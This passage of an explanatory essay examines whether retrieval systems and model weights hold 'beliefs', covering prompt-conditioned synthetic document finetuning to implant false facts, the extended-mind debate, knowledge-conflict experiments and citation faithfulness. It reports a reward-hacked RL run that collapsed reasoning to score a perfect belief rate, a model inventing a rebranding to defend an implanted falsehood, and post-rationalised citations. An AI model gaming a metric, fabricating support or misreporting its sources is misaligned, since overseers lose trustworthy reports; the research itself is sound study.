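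Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact and never mention the tag or the system prompt as its source. A response that includes "the provided facts state", even in its reasoning, counts as a failure. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training set, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. The same generator wrote these test facts and the training facts. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

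For facts that contradicted its earlier training, the trained model came close to a model given ordinary SDF on causal questions and Fermi estimates. On practical tasks, it named the prompt as its source much more often than the SDF model did. It also did worse on events after the training cutoff, which it tended to attribute to the prompt because it had no other information about them. The retrieval-based museum system likewise has no information about the Kestle Museum except what it retrieves.

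The gap was larger when the user pushed back. The user asked about the fact, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, then claimed to have checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. The original model maintained a false fact through both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Ordinary SDF models did so even more often.

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the tag. Persistence under push-back rose to 55%, and the belief rate matched ordinary SDF on some tests. They warn that this training makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the reward is almost the same as the measure. The model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more. In one of their failed runs, the model cut its reasoning to almost nothing and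 reached a belief rate of 1.0.

They therefore looked for evidence that they had not used in training. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations partway through its layers into the words those activations make more likely, and counted how many of the top ten words at each point were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.01 for both, even before reinforcement learning.

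This suggests that the trained model no longer marks the fact as false, at least in words on the list. But the model gave up the fact in more than half of the push-back conversations, and its readings for individual facts did not predict which ones it would give up. After reinforcement learning, the readings were moderately related to which facts it gave up. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a belief will last.

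The method may also work less well on larger models. When Sutradhar and Roger trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on 1,000 to 4,000 facts, it acted on new tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it mostly said that it was following the tag. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. If better models are also better at tracking where a fact came from, the method could become harder to apply as models improve.

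Ordinary SDF, which trains a model on confident documents about things that don't exist, seems to make it more credulous about other things that don't exist. The prompted version reduces this effect. The researchers asked models whether various things were real, including inventions such as the mineral "orrenite" and the Ondari River. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.01 probability of being real. Models that had each learned one false fact through ordinary SDF gave 0.34, and the prompt-conditioned model gave 0.12.

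### Inga and Otto

Philosophers have argued about a human version of the question since Clark and Chalmers (1998) published *The Extended Mind*. In the paper's example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too.

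Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, just as people believe many things they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers, who take a functionalist view, argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook guides his reasoning and action as Inga's memory guides hers.

In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark responds to the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that nobody explains Inga's walk by her belief that her memory holds the address, and that Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so the extra step is unnecessary for him too. The belief rate makes a similar distinction. A model that writes "the provided facts state that Lund is the director" fits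 the two-step description, and Sutradhar and Roger count it as a failure.

Clark and Chalmers give four features of Otto's case that support calling the entry a belief:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

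A retrieval system that searches before every answer consults its documents as consistently as Otto consults his notebook. One that skips the search when the model seems able to answer without it is less consistent, like a person who often answers without checking a diary.

How easily the system can access the fact depends on the question, because a search for loan agreements may miss the staff page. Clark and Chalmers discuss a woman named Lucy whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They would still say she has the belief if she can reach the information, but would hesitate if she had to struggle for it "with mixed results". By that standard, the case that the system believes Lund is the director is stronger when someone asks about directors than when someone asks about loans.

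The experiments bear most directly on the philosophy when it comes to automatic endorsement. An ordinary model reads a page, uses it, often names it as the source, and may drop its contents when a user objects. This falls short of Otto's trust in his notebook, and prompt-conditioned SDF trains for something closer to that trust. A system could also endorse some pages and doubt others, because a page about an inverse cube law conflicts with facts in the weights, while an unfamiliar museum's staff list does not.

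The museum system fails the condition about past endorsement, because an operator filled the index without the model's involvement. But training also puts facts into weights without the model's prior endorsement, so the condition would count against both systems. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the condition, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception, and Clark's later list leaves it out.

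An ordinary retrieval system therefore resembles Otto only in part. Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would usually fail several of their criteria, though certain files on a person's own computer might meet them. Clark later wrote that Google on a mobile phone fails because people don't automatically endorse what it returns. A small, well-kept index of museum files would come closer to meeting the criteria than a search of the open web.

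### Objections to the extended mind

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept that thinking could extend beyond the brain but deny that anyone has shown that it does. In their later *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a thinker from the fact that it is connected to the thinker. The neurons that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. They propose that cognition requires states whose meaning, unlike that of ink on paper, doesn't come from convention, and causal processes of a kind that, on present evidence, occur only in brains.

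Clark replies that the notebook alone is no more a thinker than a single neuron is, and that it counts only because of its role in the larger system. He imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their memories and read them later. Most people would call that memory, although the words get their meaning from convention.

Whoever is right about Otto, this objection applies equally to both museum systems. Adams and Aizawa list personal computers among the devices that process information differently from brains, and computers run both systems. If belief requires the brain's kind of processing, the weights-based system has no beliefs either. To credit only that system with beliefs, someone would have to argue that the contents of its weights have meaning of their own and that the text in the index does not.

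Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, raises a problem that does apply to an index. Directory assistance, the service that gives out phone numbers, is always available and easy to reach by telephone, and callers trust what the operator tells them. Without the condition that Otto endorsed the information in the past, he would believe the correct number of every listed person, which Rupert calls absurd. But if the condition stays, the notebook entry is a belief because of an earlier event inside Otto's own mind, so the boundary between mind and world still matters. Rupert prefers the more modest view that thinking depends heavily on outside aids without including them.

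Clark's requirement of trust doesn't remove the problem, because people do trust directory assistance. By the same reasoning, the system that Lewis and colleagues built would have a belief for each of its 21 million Wikipedia passages, including any that contradict one another. A defender could accept this, because ordinary usage is a poor guide to what machines believe and because weights also hold many facts that a model has never stated.

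Rupert's view is more useful for predicting what happens after an update. Clark and Chalmers leave the notebook out of their explanation of Otto's walk because it is a constant in his life, so mentioning it each time would be redundant. But operators install an index because they expect to change it. When the system switches from naming Abbott to naming Lund, the explanation has to include the page.

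### When a weak belief is an advantage

A model scores well on the robustness tests if it keeps a false fact, because researchers who implant beliefs want them to last. A museum often wants the model to give the false fact up. If the index still holds the old staff page and a registrar correctly objects that Abbott has left, the model has to give way to get the answer right, and a deeper belief may lead it to defend the wrong answer instead. Sutradhar and Roger gave one of their trained models the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, then confronted it with Apple's own history page. The model invented a rebranding in 2006 to explain why people think the company began in Cupertino.

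But a model that gives way to everyone will also abandon Lund's name when the registrar is wrong. The rebuttals in the push-back test contained no evidence beyond the claim that other sources disagreed, so yielding to them shows deference at least as much as openness to correction. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that other people can tamper with a notebook, and Clark agreed that if Otto noticed tampering and grew cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. It is sensible to be just as cautious about an index that many people can edit. A museum could run a better test by raising the same objections to true and false pages and measuring whether the model gives up the false ones more often.

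An operator might also want a model that ignores unsupported objections but changes its answer as soon as the page changes. Prompt-conditioned SDF is meant to produce something like this. Sutradhar and Roger chose a training rate at which a fact raised belief when it was in the tag but not when it appeared without the tag, so removing the fact should remove the belief. The drawback for a borrower is that the method trains the model to leave out phrases such as "according to the staff page", which would have shown her what to check.

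## Which source prevails when document and weights disagree

The retrieval-based museum system readily names Peter Lund as director of the Kestle Museum because its weights hold no other director. But many systems search for facts that their models have already learned, and a retrieved page can then contradict the weights. Suppose the developer of the weights-based system lets it search the museum's current files. The model learned in training that Joan Abbott is the director, but the staff page in its context names Lund. In the challenge tests of implanted facts, a user or a second model argued against the fact, whereas here nobody points out the disagreement.

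### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) divided knowledge conflicts into three kinds, and *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the same division. In a context-memory conflict, text in the context contradicts the model's weights, as when the page names Lund and the weights supply Abbott. In an inter-context conflict, passages in the context contradict each other, as the museum's old and new staff pages do. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights support different answers, and the model may name Abbott or Lund depending on the wording of the question.

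Documents can disagree for several reasons. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) collected the top ten Google results for each of a set of queries and had people label the type of conflict, because a query that seems likely to produce disagreement doesn't always do so. Its categories distinguish between sources that add to each other, sources that hold opposing opinions, and sources of different ages. Each category calls for a different answer. A system should follow the newer of two staff pages, but if two critics disagree about an exhibition, it should report both views.

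*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) traces conflicts within the weights mainly to contradictory training data and the limitations of knowledge editing. Fine-tuning the museum model on the new staff page could create such a conflict by adding a link to Lund without removing the link to Abbott. An operator can influence a context-memory conflict by changing the text, but can't influence a conflict within the weights that way.

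### How a conflict experiment works

In the standard experiment on context-memory conflict, researchers first ask a model a question closed-book and record its answer. They then ask again with a passage in the context that supports a different answer, and count how often the model gives each answer.

The closed-book step matters because a model that follows a false passage may have had no answer of its own. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never named a book's true author when a passage named someone else, but these models couldn't name the author without the passage either. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) guards against this by asking each model every question five times without evidence, then testing only contradictions of what the model has shown it knows.

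Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a more elaborate version in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked eight models for an answer and a background passage supporting it. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, they replaced him with Jeff Dean and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting Dean. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model its own passage and discarded the question if the model changed its answer, which happened with 2% to 17% of questions on PopQA, a test about people, places and creative works. In the main experiment, the model chose between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

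The researchers kept questions that the models had answered wrongly, because a wrong answer also comes from the weights. One model, for example, named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage that contradicted it was correct. The experiment therefore measures which source prevails, and a model that always follows documents is right only when the documents are.

Researchers usually summarise the outcome as a memorisation ratio:

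M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

where f_m is how often the model gives the answer from its weights and f_c how often it gives the answer from the passage. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, keeping its own answer on 27, following the passage on 63, and giving some third answer on 10. M is 27/90, or 30%. The ten other answers drop out of the ratio, although a user would probably count them as failures.

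### Why the early results disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by replacing one name in a passage with another. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but a model that read it still answered that the US had fought Germany. Models trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on questions about news articles gave it up to 75% of the time. Larger models did so more often. On questions like those in training, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

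Two years later, Xie and colleagues found almost the opposite. When ChatGPT read two passages that both contradicted its answer, it kept that answer in only 3.7% of cases on PopQA.

The quality of the passages accounts for part of the difference. Replacing a name can leave clues to the old one. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the altered text says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. The models they tested often kept their answers when given passages with altered names, but the same models usually gave them up when given fluent text. Fouilhé and colleagues later measured the effect on 31 open-weight models. Replacing a one-line contradiction with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points. The median increase was 19 points, which suggests that fluency is not the whole explanation.

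The early models had also learned to ignore documents. Longpre and colleagues trained theirs on questions paired with retrieved passages, and the worse the retrieval was in training, the more the models relied on memory afterwards. Many of the tests reused training questions. One model had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on its training questions, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. Adding passages with replaced names to the training data lowered the ratio on training questions to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered new questions with unseen answers by about seven points, because the model had learned to read the passage.

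The number of passages matters too. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied systems that read up to a hundred passages per question. At their best settings, these systems relied mostly on the documents. Contradictions between sources barely lowered the systems' confidence, so a user could not have used that confidence to detect the disagreement.

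Xie and colleagues varied the balance of evidence more directly. The table shows the percentage memorisation ratio on PopQA by the number of passages supporting the model's original answer.

| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 | 30 | 43 | 63 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 50 | 65 | 75 | 91 |
| PaLM 2 | 16 | 16 | 57 | 54 | 70 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 35 | 58 | 65 | 84 |

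GPT-4 almost always gave up its answer when both passages contradicted it, but kept it half the time when one passage in three supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though a preference for familiar wording could explain part of it, since the model itself had written a supporting passage. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama 2 kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last, while GPT-4 hardly changed.

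These results make leftover copies in an index more worrying. If a search returns two old staff pages and the new one, a model that learned Abbott's name in training will find the same name in most of the passages. In this experiment, the four models kept their original answer between 70% and 91% of the time in that situation. Dates on real pages could help a model choose correctly, but the experiment's passages were not dated versions of the same page.

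### Confidence and plausibility

A system that always follows its documents will repeat their mistakes. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) cites this case as a reason to test whether models can tell when a document is wrong.

ClashEval used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. It then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. A number might become a tenth of its true value, or ten times as large. A person named Bob Green might become Rob Greene, then the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, then the absurd Blob Lawnface. The table shows, in percentages, how six models responded when only one source was right.

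| Model | Kept its right answer | Followed a wrong document | Followed a right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59 | 31 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 44 | 40 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | 49 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 61 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 63 | 84 |
| Llama 3 | 21 | 53 | 79 |

The first two columns cover cases where only the model's own answer was right. The remaining answers matched neither source. GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed right documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore follow fewer wrong documents without also following fewer right ones. All six models are now old, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

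The further a document's answer was from the truth, the less often models followed it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30. GPT-4o followed documents that gave 30 or 45, but answered 20 when they gave 3, 12 or 300. This tendency protects users from absurd errors more than from plausible ones. A page that names the wrong person as the Kestle's director, for example, would look as plausible as a correct one.

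Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's closed-book answer. They fitted straight lines to the results, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 would follow the document about 32 percentage points less often than one that gives it 0.2.

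They used this finding to correct answers after the model had produced them. The simplest rule compares the probability of the model's answer without the document to the probability of its answer with it, and keeps the more probable one. But models give high probabilities to almost anything they read in a document. A better, adjusted rule ranks each probability among those of other answers produced the same way, with or without a document, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.85 without the document, higher than 80% of answers without documents, and another has 0.97 with it, higher than only 40% of answers with documents. The simple rule keeps the second answer, while the adjusted rule keeps the first. With GPT-4o, the simple rule raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, and the adjusted rule raised it to 75.4%.

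The adjusted rule also made GPT-4o keep more of its own wrong answers when the document was right, raising their share from 2.1% to 8.5%. This error would be more common for facts that change. The model's weights stay the same when Abbott leaves, and so does its confidence in her name, so a rule based on confidence would keep that name even when a page corrects it.

Wu and colleagues also added four similar documents to the altered one. GPT-4o then followed the wrong document 38% of the time instead of 58%. This is compatible with the finding that many passages override a model's memory, because the extra documents didn't necessarily repeat the false answer. The researchers chose them for their similarity to the question. Extra documents sometimes made models less likely to follow a correct document too. Claude Opus followed right documents 90% of the time when it had one document and 78%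 when it had five.

### Earlier answers and explicit instructions

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that researchers had been comparing results from three different situations, and predicts what matters most in each. The quality of the document should matter most when the model simply reads it and answers. How well the model knows the fact should matter most when its own answer competes with the document, for example because it has already stated that answer in the conversation. The instructions should matter most when they specify which source to use.

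To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, each with a sentence stating a false answer, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter". The questions ranged from little-known subjects to well-known ones, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. In one version, the sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the user then told it that a new source disagreed and gave it the sentence. In a further test with 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false sentence.

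| Model | Sentence alone, little-known | Sentence alone, well-known | After answering, little-known | After answering, well-known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

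Four of the five models followed a lone sentence almost every time, however well-known the fact was. Popularity mattered much more once a model had given its own answer. In the paper's statistical model, the odds that Claude follows the sentence rather than keeping its own answer fall by about a third each time a subject's page views grow 2.7-fold. If Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) for a subject with 100 views a month, it does so 76% of the time (about 3 to 1) for one with 10,000.

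GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when the user's message reported the model's earlier answer, but 84% of the time when that answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. A user who asks who directs a museum and then pastes in its new staff page may therefore get a different answer from one who pastes the page at the start.

Instructions made the largest difference in this study. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and DeepSeek 71% of the time, so an operator can't rely on that instruction with every model.

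Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, give reasons to doubt that instructions determine which source prevails, even in strong models. They varied the task while keeping the contradictions the same. They first asked each model the same question in several wordings, and counted an answer as the model's belief only if the model gave it consistently and rejected the alternative. They then wrote passages that contradicted the belief, some plausible and some implausible. For example, if a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

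When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge hardly mattered. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When told to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its original answer. Stronger wording in the instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

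Several things could explain why these results look so different from GPT-5.5's 6%. Jeripity Venkata's contradictions were single sentences, and the instruction included a warning that the document could be wrong. Sun and colleagues' plausible passages were longer and came from collections of questions with more than one supported answer, so there was better reason for a model to change its answer. The models and answer formats also differed. An instruction to rely on training may therefore protect against a bare false claim much better than against a well-argued page.

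Repetition can be as effective as argument. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the model's belief was wrong, models followed the passage more often. Repeating the passage to match that length worked about as well or better when the task was to follow it, and interfered less when the task was to ignore it. The remaining errors tended towards whichever answer appeared most often. Fouilhé and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. When they stated a false capital twice instead of once, models of every size followed it in 85% to 97% of cases. If an index holds five copies of the same press release, the model may treat them as five separate pieces of evidence.

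A model's own knowledge also affects how it grades other models' answers. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that says people can treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked an answer based on the passage as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less than two humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). A conflict experiment that uses such a grader may undercount cases where a model followed the document, so Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for most of their tests.

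### Size, training and wording

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models short prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and found that models answered with the true capital more often when the country appeared frequently in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far this finding generalises, using 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and six kinds of fact.

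Larger models generally kept the memorised answer more often, although the effect varied between model families. The frequency effect was clear in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest. This may be because models trained on far more text store even rare facts firmly, or because the researchers had to estimate frequency from a general collection of text that may not match Qwen3's training data. The capitals in this test may also be too familiar to show the full effect, whereas PopQA includes much more obscure facts.

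The training that turns a base model into an assistant had no consistent effect on the rate of memorised answers. The rate fell by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 models, rose by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3, and fell by 5 points in the Ministral-3 versions trained to reason. An operator therefore can't predict which source a model will follow just from knowing that it has had such training.

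The wording of the question mattered more than any of these. After reading a false capital, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised one 0% of the time with the question-and-answer prompt, but 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead. Placing an unrelated paragraph of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate by up to 39 points in other models.

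In these experiments, the models completed raw text without the conversation format that assistants normally use, and the reasoning models had no time to reason. The exact figures may not apply to a deployed assistant, but they cast doubt on any claim, based on a single prompt, that one model relies on its documents more than another does. The museum would learn more by testing its system with the questions borrowers actually ask.

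### Facts that change, and documents from real searches

Most conflict experiments use facts that never change, such as who directed an old film. Retrieval is most useful for facts that do.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes DynamicQA, a dataset that separates fixed facts from facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Adding a passage shifted a model's answers about fixed facts more than its answers about changing or disputed ones, so the facts that most need updating were the hardest to update from a document. How often a fact changes predicted a model's resistance to the passage better than how popular its subject was. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, the correlation with how much a passage shifted the answer was −0.27 for change over time and −0.10 for popularity.

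This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models resist documents only when they are sure of their answers. A model that has read about several directors of a museum should be less sure who the current one is, and so easier to correct. Yet in the same data, the variety of a model's own answers had almost no correlation with the effect of the passage (0.003). Wu and colleagues found that confidence did matter, but they measured it by token probability, on different models and questions. It is still unclear how uncertainty in the weights affects which source prevails.

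Jeripity Venkata also looked for an effect of change and found that, after accounting for popularity, the number of times people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict whether models would follow a false sentence. But most of the questions were about stable facts, such as who wrote or directed a work, and the edits could concern anything in the entry. The test therefore measured how much attention editors give a subject, and its result does little to weaken the finding about changing facts.

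These findings give conflicting predictions for the Kestle Museum. Its director changes from time to time, which might make the model less likely to follow the new page. But the museum is obscure, so the model probably associates it only weakly with Abbott, unless the developer trained it on many versions of the old page. A famous museum that has just appointed a new director would be a harder case, because its director also changes and the model probably associates it strongly with the previous one.

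Tests that use invented contradictions may also exaggerate the problem. Augenstein reports on DRUID, a dataset that pairs claims with documents from real searches. The retrieved documents rarely conflicted with the model's memory, and models rejected the context less often than tests on artificial data suggested. Models made more use of pages from fact-checking sites, which tend to be direct and assertive, and of pages that closely resembled the query. They were less faithful to long documents. The group also compared methods for making models use context better, from changing the prompt to changing the model's internals, and none was best overall. An operator should therefore check that the search finds the page and that the page states the fact plainly.

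### Context heads and memory heads

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head selects information from the tokens the model has read so far and adds a vector to the model's running representation. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the vectors from the heads, the layer adds

o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

and researchers can test one head by multiplying its vector by a number α. Setting α to 0 switches the head off, and a value above 1 strengthens it. If switching off a head makes the model give the memorised answer more often, the head favours the context.

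Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found that some attention heads promote the answer in the context and others promote the memorised one. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) also identified context heads and memory heads, and proposed removing or altering the heads that cause a conflict while the model runs. If every head had a fixed role, an operator could make a model follow its documents by switching off its memory heads.

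According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that a slight change in the degree of conflict can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse. Suppose the model scores "Lund" 1.0 higher than "Abbott", and one head contributes 1.5 of that difference. Switching the head off puts Abbott ahead by 0.5. If someone then rewords the staff page and the head's contribution becomes −0.5, switching it off favors Lund instead. An operator who had tested only the first wording would wrongly expect it to favor Abbott.

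Li, Chen and Tong also found that the effect of changing several heads together is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects. Later layers take the output of earlier ones as input, so changing one head can alter the input to others. Their method, JUICE, runs the model twice to make such changes more reliable. The first run records the output of the heads that contribute most to the desired answer, and the second adds that output back, scaled by a chosen factor. The user has to choose beforehand which source should prevail.

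According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) found two causes of answers that depart from a document. Some attention heads fail to retain information from the document, and some feed-forward layers add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the document. The second cause fits the view behind ROME that feed-forward layers store the links between subjects and facts.

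Fouilhé and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the model's final step to its internal state after each layer, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In every model family they tested, the memorised and contextual answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern for conflicts within the weights. They trained one copy of a model on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. They trained a second copy on only one biography of each person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. The second copy then became more certain still, while the first became less certain as the competing university gained probability.

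The researchers then inserted the output of one attention layer from the consistent copy into the conflicted one. In three of the four models, changing the most effective layer switched the answer to the other university in roughly 60% to 65% of cases, but in GPT-2 XL the rate was only 21%. When facts from DynamicQA replaced the invented people, the rates fell to between 14% and 43%. Heads devoted to just one of the competing facts were much rarer for the real facts, and the researchers found no single circuit that handled conflicts in general. Interventions that work on invented people may therefore have much less effect on facts that appeared often in a model's training data, such as those about a real museum.

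### When document and weights agree

All these experiments need the document and the weights to give different answers. The memorisation ratio is based on how often the model gives each one. If the staff page and the weights both gave Lund, every correct answer would count on both sides, and the ratio would be the same whether the model read the page or ignored it.

The experiment shows that a model can switch its answer to Lund when the page contradicts its weights. It doesn't show which source the model uses when the two agree. In that case, the model might take the name from the page, produce it from its weights, or use both. Because heads change roles with the degree of conflict, a result from conflicting sources may not hold when the sources agree.

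A model that keeps its own answer when a page contradicts it may still rely on pages that agree with it, as the effect of a single supporting passage suggests. A document can also displace a fact without contradicting it. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage, it repeated its earlier firm answer in only 10% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72%.

Suppose an auditor confirms that the museum's system follows the staff page in 99 of 100 invented cases where the page contradicts the weights. She then has good evidence that changing the page would change the system's answer in similar cases. But if the system names Lund, and both the page and the weights support that answer, she can't tell from her test which source produced it. To find out, she would need evidence from inside the model, such as probes of its activations or experiments on its cache.

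## What an audit can show about where an answer came from

Suppose the Kestle Museum's system tells a borrower that Peter Lund signs loan agreements, and the borrower's insurer later asks for the basis of that answer. If the system uses retrieval, an auditor can open the index and read the staff page. If it answers from its weights alone, she has no page to open. The case for retrieval as the more auditable design has three premises:

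1. An auditor can read the documents.
2. The answer depended on them.
3. Changing them would change the answer.

If all three hold, the auditor can find the basis of an answer, judge whether it is sound, and correct it if it isn't. Premise 1 holds for the museum's index, and an operator who logs each search can also show which passages reached the model. Premises 2 and 3 are plausible when the model's weights contain nothing about the museum, but they are harder to establish when Lund's name is in both the weights and the staff page.

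Premise 2 is about an answer the system has already given, and premise 3 is about its answers after an update. Either can be true without the other. A model may take Lund's name from the page and still name him after someone deletes the page, because its weights also store the name. A successful update doesn't show where an earlier answer came from, because the page and the weights may have contained the same name before the update.

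### Correct citations and faithful citations

Many retrieval systems cite a passage for each sentence, but these citations don't establish premise 2. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model with the capital of Germany stored in its weights can write "Berlin", then look for a passage that agrees and cite it, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The result is identical to that of a model that read the passage first.

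Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to answer from documents. After the model answered a question and cited its sources, they copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", into another passage and asked the question again. A faithful citation should not move to a passage merely because it contains that phrase. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

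These figures need a comparison with how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) made that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the citation rate by a loose count was 79–90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate came from the choice of passages. For relevant passages the model had not cited, the rate was zero without planted words. With four planted words, the model cited the passage for the same claim in 9–15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based tests and 3% on a test based on web pages.

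In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon. Training models to search and answer correctly didn't help. Three models trained this way from the same Qwen model had similar rates, although the study could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points.

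A citation that moves is unreliable evidence of the source, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the weights. The model could have read the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. These experiments measure how often citations are faulty, and the share of answers that come from memory could be higher or lower than that rate.

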